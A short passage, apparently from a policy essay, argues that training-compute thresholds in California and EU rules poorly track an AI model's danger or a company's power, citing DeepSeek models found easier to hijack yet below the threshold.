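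A model's danger can be even less closely related to its compute. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that DeepSeek's latest models at the time were below California's compute threshold, although US government testing had found them far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. An itemised statement would have made their compute figures more precise but still put them below the threshold.

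The figures are also a poor measure of a company's power. A firm could train ten models with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each and never cross the EU threshold, despite using more compute in total than a rival that trained a single model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The 62 million people the invented model reaches could include a few million who rely on it for every important decision, or none.
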